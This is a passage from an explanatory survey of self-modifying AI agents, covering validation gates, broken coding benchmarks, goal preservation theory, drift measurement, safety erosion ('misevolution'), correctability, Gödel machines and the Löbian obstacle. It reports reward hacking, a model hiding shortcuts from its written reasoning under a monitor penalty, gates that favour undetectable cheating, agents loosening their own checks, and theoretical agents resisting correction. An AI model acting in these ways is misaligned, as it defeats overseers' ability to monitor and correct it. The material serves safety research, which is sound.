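Real coding agents also break several of the assumptions. The proofs assume that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed source, but an agent in use meets different work over time, partly because of what it did earlier. Some loops also choose their tests by past results. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, can give extra weight to tasks that some earlier version failed, because Liu and colleagues consider those tasks informative. The proofs also assume that validation results don't influence which edits the proposer suggests, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine plans its edits from the hidden tests of tasks its agents have failed. Finally, the proofs treat one kind of change at a time, while a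 single edit to a scaffold may change its instructions, tools and memory together.

The capacity cap is the hardest part to apply, because nobody has a good way to measure the capacity of a scaffold around a language model. If the model is frozen, limiting the code's length is a valid cap, since only so many programs fit in a given number of characters. But this cap is very loose. A thousand characters at eight bits each allow a capacity of up to 8,000, and by the same formula the gate would need over three million tasks.

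An agent without such a cap need not get worse. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that modern neural networks often work far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts. But without the guarantee, good validation scores alone no longer prove that the agent will do well on new cases. To prove that an agent will actually keep expanding until the guarantee fails, they also have to assume that its utility function directly rewards extra capacity. Even without such a reward, nothing stops the growth unless somebody imposes a cap.

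The guarantee also depends on the gate's limits not being loosened. An agent that gains from looser limits has a reason to loosen them, so Wang, Dorchen and Jin require either that the gate be fixed or that every edit to it preserve the same cap. If edits are allowed, something has to check them, and that checker needs protecting too. The researchers say they haven't solved this regress. Putting the gate in the protected part avoids this problem as long as the protection holds.

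### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The two-gate rule is based on a candidate's own errors, which may be a poor guide to how well the candidate will write the next edits. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this on the archives of completed runs. They compared the best score among each agent's descendants with the number a system would have used to decide whether that agent should become a parent.

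The scores only weakly predicted descendants' success. Those that SICA uses had a correlation of 0.44 with descendants' success on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the figures were 0.28 and 0.38. Noise weakens any correlation, and a score from a few dozen tasks is a noisy measure even of programming, so some of the weakness is probably due to chance rather than a real gap between programming and self-editing.

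The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It measures the share of its tests that the whole clade passes. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 27 and 24, while agent B solves 25 and its children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher on its own (50% against 42%), but B is more likely to be the next parent because its clade passes 94 of 180 tests (52%), compared with 81 of 180 (45%) for A's. Pooling the tests also reduces noise, because a pass rate based on 180 results varies less than one based on 60.

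At each step, the system either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task, and agents that are doing well get more of the tests. With 800 tests in total, its rule allows about 55 agents, whereas giving each agent a full set of 60 tasks would allow 13. At the end, the system chooses the winner by a pessimistic estimate of ability, so an agent that passed 80 out of 100 tests ranks above one that passed 9 out of 10.

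The clade measure predicted descendants' success much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. The calculation excludes the test results most directly tied to the outcome, because including them would have made the prediction partly circular. Both correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. When all agents count equally, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for SICA.

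All three systems then had 800 tests to improve the same starting agent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the agent's score from 40.0% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The saving in computing is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

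In a longer run, Wang, Piękos and colleagues raised the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. They also ran a fresh test on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that had played no part in the search, where the gain was 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%. So most of the improvement seems to be real, although 5.3 points is only 11 tasks.

### How benchmarks wear out

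Margins, fresh tasks and clades all guard against errors caused by chance. They don't help if the tests reward the wrong thing, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result every time.

Nearly every system in this field has used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after software engineers had checked the problems. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so correct solutions fail. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check for.

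The models had also been trained on some of the answers, because AI companies use the public software projects that the problems come from as training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled the release notes of the software it was repairing.

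The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without knowing the hidden tests, an honest score could not go much above 84%. *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Fable 5 is a very strong programmer, but skill alone can hardly explain the last ten points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

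OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a second audit found about 30% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

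In a self-modification loop, an overly strict test mostly wastes good edits. A test that checks too little is more dangerous, because it passes unfinished work and so favours agents that produce it. Human reviewers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro. A subtler problem is that an edit could raise the score by prompting the language model to recall the official fix, without making the agent any better at unfamiliar work. This could happen even if the model is frozen, when the comparison may seem fair because the incumbent and the candidate remember the same things.

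### Scores and real work

It's hard to check benchmark scores against real work, partly because people give the hardest jobs to the strongest models. The US government created a natural experiment in June 2026 when it banned access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 steady users of Opus 4.8. The share of the developers' proposed code changes that were merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

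This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks, because more than 90% of the changes were accepted anyway, which left a better model little room to raise the acceptance rate. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers themselves had approved 95%. Hua's study may mainly show that the acceptance rate is a poor measure too.

Epoch AI tried a slower method. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks can mislead because their designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because AI companies sometimes train models to score well on them.

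*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A gate that used only the index would have treated them as equals. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any loop whose evaluator is a language model.

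Human grading of real work is a better measure than an automatic benchmark, but people can't grade every edit. They could occasionally grade versions that the automatic tests have already accepted. If the benchmark score keeps rising but the grades for real work don't, the loop has probably started to exploit its tests.

### Optimising a safety measure

An evaluator can score safety as well as skill. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes the shortcuts they are taking. Developers can therefore read it to look for objective hacking, which is raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case of it.

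Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore reduce its penalties either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

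If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from one pair of runs. The effect may also differ between models. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly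 and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A gate can produce the same result without any training. Suppose 100 candidates take a forbidden shortcut and 11 of them don't mention it in their logs. A gate that searches the logs will reject the other 89, so any of the 100 that pass will be ones it cannot detect. Later versions will inherit their code.

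Designers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one safety measure out of the gate and using it only for monitoring, much as they keep fresh tasks out of the search. Engineers can easily undo this separation by discarding each version that triggers an alarm and restarting the loop until none does, because they are then using the measure for selection. Instead, they have to find the cause of each alarm and correct the part of the loop that favoured the bad version.

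## Would a system that can change itself keep its goals?

An evaluator detects only what its tests measure, so an edit could change an agent's goals and leave its score the same. According to one influential argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would guard against such edits, because later versions with different goals would work against its current goals. Researchers have proved versions of this for idealised agents. Current self-modifying systems are far from that ideal, and in experiments some of them lost much of their safe behaviour within a few rounds.

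### The argument for goal preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes an agent's goals by a utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is. The agent picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest score. Replacing the utility function is also an action, and it would redirect everything the agent does afterwards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy what it used to value, so while it still loves books, it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

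An agent might still change its goals in a few cases. In a conflict, it might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting its opponents see the change, since this would deter them from attacking. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that an agent might accept new goals if the alternative was being shut down.

That paper also describes a chess robot that would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The drive to preserve goals therefore makes bad goals harder to correct, even though it also protects good ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers this problem worse for an agent that is supposed to learn its values while it operates, because its current values give it a reason to interfere with the learning and it has many opportunities to do so.

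Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a short proof. At each step, his agent chooses an action and also the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow next. The value of policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects, and u is the utility function. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The same u scores every future step, whatever policy is in charge by then. An agent that already chooses the best available option by u at every step can't do strictly better by switching to another policy, so it never switches.

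Hibbard assumes that γ is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. The last assumption matters a lot because, without it, an agent that rated keeping and replacing its policy equally might do either.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates its plans. They study policy modification, which changes how the agent chooses actions, and utility modification, which changes its goals and, through them, its choices. The agent can make changes of either kind at any time, and they always judge its performance by the utility function it started with.

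To evaluate a plan, an agent needs a utility function to score the future and an assumption about which policy it will follow in that future. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations of the two.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to act | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Wants to change its goals |
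| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command resets the agent's utility function to a constant 1, so every outcome counts as perfect.

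We can compare the three agents using invented numbers. Let γ be 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total, the most any plan can achieve. Suppose good play yields 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total. If the agent resets its utility function, it no longer has a reason to choose good moves, and its play yields 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. In the formal model, the agent can make a chess move and modify itself in the same step.

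The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. Resetting is worth 10 and continuing to play is worth 5, so it resets. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent, since no plan can score higher than a constant 1. Its behavior after the reset is harder to predict. It may be indifferent to being switched off, or it may act only to stay on and stop anyone from restoring the old function.

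The ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but expects to keep playing as it does now even if its code changes. It therefore values both options at 5 and may choose either. Everitt and colleagues prove that this indifference holds in general, so such an agent could ruin itself by accident. Hibbard assumes that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Under that assumption an ignorant agent would never change itself, and the problem would not have appeared.

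The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that its play will get worse after the reset. It expects 0.5 from the present move and 0.9 × 1 from the rest, for a total of 1.4 instead of 5. It therefore keeps its utility function unchanged.

The theorem for realistic agents is that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also make optimal choices by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose badly in some situation that might come up next. The agent gives every such situation a nonzero probability, so adopting that successor has a strictly lower expected value than staying the same, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. A realistic agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as its choices remain as good.

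Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the effects of self-modification and uses the agent's current utility function to evaluate the future.

A self-modification loop has no single value function, but it can make similar mistakes. If a candidate is allowed to rewrite the evaluator and is then scored by the new version, the loop resembles the hedonistic agent, because the easiest way to raise the score is to write a test that everything passes. The cached search tool, which kept returning text from a closed folder, is closer to the ignorant case, because nobody foresaw how the edit would change the agent's later behaviour.

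### What the theorem leaves open

A realistic agent keeps the goals it starts with, even if its designers made a mistake in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist attempts to fix the mistake. If its designers wanted it to keep learning what people value, it might also modify itself to stop learning, because further learning could change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues consider safety against self-modification "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

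The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs either. The chess agent's utility is the reward that the chess program reports, so even a realistic agent might alter that program to report false wins, while leaving its own utility function unchanged. In his talk, Omohundro suggests defining utility by the games actually won instead of by a number stored in the machine. In a self-modification loop, the evaluator is the equivalent of the chess program.

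The proof also requires an agent that always finds the best action and correctly predicts what its successor will do. Prediction is a problem even in principle for an agent that relies on proofs, because of a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. As for finding the best action, one might expect a nearly perfect agent to be nearly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that this needn't be so. If an agent's plan at the start is within ε of the best possible value, the most it can be losing from step t onwards is

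min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

and in the worst case the loss comes close to this limit. The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a loss that begins 44 steps from now counts for only about 1% of its size today. An agent that is within 0.1 of the maximum of 10 could therefore adopt a successor that, 44 steps later, achieves nothing at all. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% error, this would take about 460 steps.

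Other imperfections are less dangerous. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs, its losses don't grow over time, because it never adopts a successor that looks worse to it. Tětek and colleagues stress that their results describe worst cases rather than predictions, and that their model leaves out correction by people. But no real system optimises perfectly, so the theorem alone doesn't assure us that a real system will keep its goals.

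Language models are even further from these agents. Developers train them to predict text and then to produce responses that score well, and the resulting model contains no utility function that someone could read out and compare between versions. What an agent built on such a model tries to do depends on its weights, instructions, memory and tools, and a loop may edit any of these. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to acquire explicit utility functions eventually, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. That may be true of much more capable systems, but in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the gate rather than the agent determines which successors are kept, so nothing protects a goal that the tests don't measure.

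### Measuring drift

Without a proof that a system's goals will last, designers can try to measure drift, a gradual change in its goals or behaviour over many accepted modifications. Drift is hard to notice by comparing each version only with the one before, because each change may be small.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore compare each version with the first. Their system is simpler than the loops described so far, because it revises answers rather than code. The language model Qwen3-8B answers a question, receives feedback and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system calculates a goal drift index:

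GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

Each term measures distance from the baseline. For the semantic term, the system converts the first and current answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them. The term is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are perpendicular. The distributional term compares the recent answers as a group with the early ones. The structural term is the average proportional change in features like length and number of lines, and the lexical term compares how often each word occurs. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the stopping threshold of 0.44 to match human judgements of which answers had drifted substantially.

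The index measures change of any kind, good or bad. Suppose a model adds one line to a program, and that line deletes the user's files. The semantic and lexical terms might be 0.05 and the other two 0.10, which gives an index of 0.075, far below the threshold. A complete rewrite that corrects a wrong answer could score much higher.

A second safeguard is meant to catch specific faults by calculating the share of explicit rules that an answer satisfies. For code, these rules include valid syntax and no forbidden imports. The run stops if the share falls to zero. If an answer breaks only some of the rules, the next prompt lists the broken rules and asks the model to comply, but nothing enforces this request. The safeguard is therefore binding only when an answer breaks every rule. A third safeguard estimates the risk that quality will fall back to an earlier level.

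Sahoo and colleagues tested this on 189 tasks, 63 each for code, mathematical reasoning and truthfulness. The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 (18.3%) for code and from 0.689 to 0.805 (16.8%) for mathematical reasoning, with no rule violations in either. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8%, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabricated claims. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36 for all three types.

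The gain in quality per unit of drift also fell. Sahoo and colleagues divide the gain by the index and report that this ratio began near 1.0, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, when most of the benefit has arrived. The exact figures are doubtful, however. For truthfulness, the reported ratio is 0.60, but the average gain of 0.026 divided by the average index of 0.354 is about 0.07. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but this gap is large.

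Other parts of the evidence are thin too. The weights and thresholds come from 18 calibration tasks according to one passage and six according to another. There was also no run without the safeguards, so it's impossible to know whether they prevented anything, though Sahoo and colleagues think such a run would probably have drifted more. The experiment shows that a loop can track its distance from a starting point with little compute, but not that this distance measures a change in goals.

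### How safe behaviour wears away

A more direct approach is to test an agent's safety before and after it modifies itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They call harmful changes that arise from self-improvement without any attacker "misevolution".

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Its weights did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the experiment and 54.4% when it could see its notes. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, it neither refused nor succeeded.

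Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved programming problems. The resulting workflow, which looks harmless, made three attempts and combined them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for malicious software.

In the tool tests, the agent first did a harmless task, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive file. It was then given a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 cases, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, and the worst model, GPT-4o, did so in 76%. These rates were measured only after tool reuse, with no earlier rate for comparison, so they are weaker evidence that self-modification caused the problem.

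Retraining the model on tasks it had set itself also made it gradually less safe over a run of 200 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found that safety also declined in three model families under two self-evolution methods. Refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps, then settled at 70% to 75%. The paper predicts that longer runs would do further damage, though the levelling off is some evidence against that.

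Drift can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with a memory of its past conversations and their customer ratings. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was giving refunds far too readily. Monitoring that extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the change.

The models in that study are now old, and comparing an agent before and after it changes can't always show which change caused a failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy of each agent could revise its own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and a paired copy could not. In one case, an agent responded to feedback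 on an early task by writing itself a useful instruction, but then applied it too broadly and disclosed access information that a later task didn't need. The unchanged copy kept that information private.

The agents that could revise themselves completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they also failed safety tests that their unchanged paired copies passed. How common such failures are in ordinary use remains unknown, because Das and colleagues searched for them. An automated procedure rewrote each safety test up to five times to find a version that the changed agent failed and the unchanged one passed. Kimi K2.5 also judged the results, including its own. The pairing is still good evidence that an agent's own edits can cause failures without any malicious input.

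It's unclear whether any of these agents changed its goals. An agent that refuses fewer requests after reading its notes may do so only because safety considerations have less influence on its responses when the prompt is long. The result is much the same for a user, but the cause affects how easy the problem is to fix.

### Keeping the system correctable

If designers can't be sure that the original goals are right or will last, they might instead try to preserve people's ability to correct the system. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that this ability is the more fundamental requirement. A safe system must still behave acceptably now, but tests of present behaviour can't show whether people will be able to change it later. The paper calls a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of changes that its gate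 allows, it can still take in corrections, new rules and new goals in a way that generalises.

An agent could lose its ability to learn from human corrections without becoming hostile. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and corrections, and can adjust how much weight to give each. Corrections sometimes lower its rewards, so edits that give corrections less weight tend to raise its score. After many such edits, the agent performs well and passes its usual safety tests, but a correction that would once have changed its behaviour has almost no effect. It could also learn to obey a correction only in the exact cases people had shown it.

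Wang and colleagues propose measuring this directly. Their test would give each candidate the same small set of corrections and check how much its behaviour changes on related cases it hasn't seen. The gate would reject any candidate whose behaviour changes too little. This extends their earlier two-gate rule, which limited how much a candidate could learn to fit.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives little support to their case for teachability. They trained a simple classifier up to a fixed limit, let another copy continue past it, and then gave both the same corrections. Before the corrections, accuracy was 91.7% in the first copy and 91.5% in the second. The corrections improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.33, so the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The classifier also never modified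 itself. They describe the experiment as a toy illustration, and their case rests on their argument.

The results from Shao and colleagues are a better test, though not designed as one. After the coding agent's refusal rate had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, the researchers told it to treat its notes as references rather than rules. The rate rose to 66.9%, recovering only about 28% of the loss. But the agent's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the notes would restore the version that refused 99.4%, whether or not the agent learned from the correction. When a system edits only its scaffold, the ability to correct it depends mainly on people having an archive the agent can't alter and noticing when they need it.

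Repair is harder once the loop has changed the model's weights. Extra safety training on one self-trained model raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. Going back to the old weights would restore the earlier behaviour but lose everything the model had learned since. Whether the model still responds well to correction therefore matters much more when the weights have changed.

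The refund agent shows a weakness in the case for teachability. It responded readily to human feedback, but that feedback came from customers who wanted refunds. Accepting corrections from anyone leaves an agent open to corruption. Goal preservation has the opposite weakness, since an agent that nobody can corrupt may also be impossible to correct. A workable design has to let operators change the agent's rules while blocking changes from customers, web pages and the agent's own notes. Wang and colleagues suggest protected channels for corrections and, as with their two-gate rule, a gate that the agent can't edit.

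The two aims also conflict when designers measure them. An index like the one in *SAHOO* would count a successful correction as drift, so a strict limit on drift might block the correction. Designers who want both have to reset the baseline after each authorised correction. The reset mechanism has to be in the protected part of the system, because an agent that could reset its own baseline could keep the index from registering drift.

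## Can a system prove that its next version is safe?

A test checks a new version on a limited number of cases, whereas a proof can cover every case. If a gate accepted only changes with a proof of safety, gaps in the tests would matter much less. A system can prove some useful facts about its next version. But logic limits how far it can rely on its own proofs, and a proof covers only a property that somebody has defined exactly.

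### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One is a problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. Some axioms describe the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory. Others describe the machine's own starting software, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. A program can contain a full description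 of itself, just as it can print its own source code.

The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. Their instructions can add only axioms and valid inferences, so every line they produce is a theorem. They can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code. The aim is to prove one statement about that rewrite, called the target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

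Here u is the utility function, and switching means running the rewrite. If the searcher finds a proof before t₁, the machine switches. Nothing else in the starting software can trigger a switch.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose its expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, and rewrite A would raise this to 110. But within an hour the searcher would find rewrite B, which would raise it to 130, and adopting A now would rule B out. The expected reward for not switching is then 130 rather than 100, so the target theorem for A is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. This is why Schmidhuber describes every rewrite the machine makes as globally optimal. The optimum is relative to the machine's axioms and utility function, and to the other rewrites its searcher would find. If the utility function rewards harmful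 outcomes, the machine will adopt rewrites that it has proved are better at producing them.

In a Gödel machine, the hardware reserves the clock and the input channel, but a rewrite can change everything else, including the proof searcher and the routine that checks for a target theorem. It can even change the utility function if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard. Schmidhuber says the machine might delete its proof searcher if the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, because searching for proofs would only waste time. The rule "change nothing without a proof" is therefore certain to bind the first rewrite, but later versions will keep it only if it serves the utility function.

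### Why nobody has built one

One obstacle is the time it can take to find a proof. The searcher gives longer proof-generating programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 50 instructions long, its share is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Finding the proof could then take about 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but first it would have to find a proof that doing so was worthwhile.

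The axioms are a harder problem. For a coding agent, they would have to describe how a language model with billions of weights behaves on tasks it has never seen, and nobody knows how to write such a description. Schmidhuber deals with uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability and proving statements about expected rewards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such proofs must assume prior probabilities for different environments, and that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. Because of practical difficulties like these, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests, as does the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped Wang and colleagues design.

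Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people could do little with such improvements either. But programmers improve software every day without proving that their changes help, so a machine that required proof could miss many useful changes.

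Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related limit on automatic gates: no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, a candidate could contain a copy of the gate and use it to work out the gate's verdict on the candidate itself. The candidate then performs badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so the gate is wrong either way.

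A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs never accepts a bad one, but Moser and colleagues show that it must fail to accept infinitely many good ones. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes it harder to construct a change that it misjudges. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though it gives no reason to think the person would judge better.

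A time limit on testing defeats this trick, because the candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit. The gate can then reliably find improvements in the score, but the score may leave out something important. Moser and colleagues construct an example, shown here with ten tasks. The incumbent can solve all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve another, even with more time. After five accepted changes, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent could solve with enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional retests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

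### The Löbian obstacle

Proofs raise another difficulty when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose agent A takes an action only if a theory T (a set of axioms and rules of inference) proves that the action is safe. A is considering a faster successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. By examining B's code, A can prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe. To approve B, however, A also needs to know that those actions really will be safe. T must therefore prove the following for every action that B might take:

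if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe

In nearly all the cases that matter, Löb's theorem (1955) prevents T from proving that an action is safe if T proves it safe, even though anyone who trusts T would agree. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises the theorem as saying that if a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth, it can prove the statement itself. A can therefore approve B only if T already proves that each of B's possible actions is safe. A would have to work out B's decisions in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor.

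The proof is short. Let φ be any statement, and suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". T can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting these together, T proves φ.
3. By the starting assumption, φ is therefore true. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
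4. But that is what L means, so T proves L.
5. T can now prove that it proves L, and with step 3 this gives a proof of φ.

The argument works for any φ. If a theory includes the principle that whatever it proves is true, it can therefore prove both that an action is safe and that it isn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying agents in 2013, and the problem became known as the Löbian obstacle. It could also arise for a Gödel machine, because the value of a rewrite depends partly on the rewrites the new version will make later.

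### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations the agent is back to T and can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations, but the sequence still ends. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

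*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. In a self-modification loop, the machine would be able to edit its reasoning code but not the code that carries out actions, so the protected code couldn't improve. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Its agents believe only what they have strong evidence for and don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in this logic, but the agents also have no general confidence in their own beliefs.

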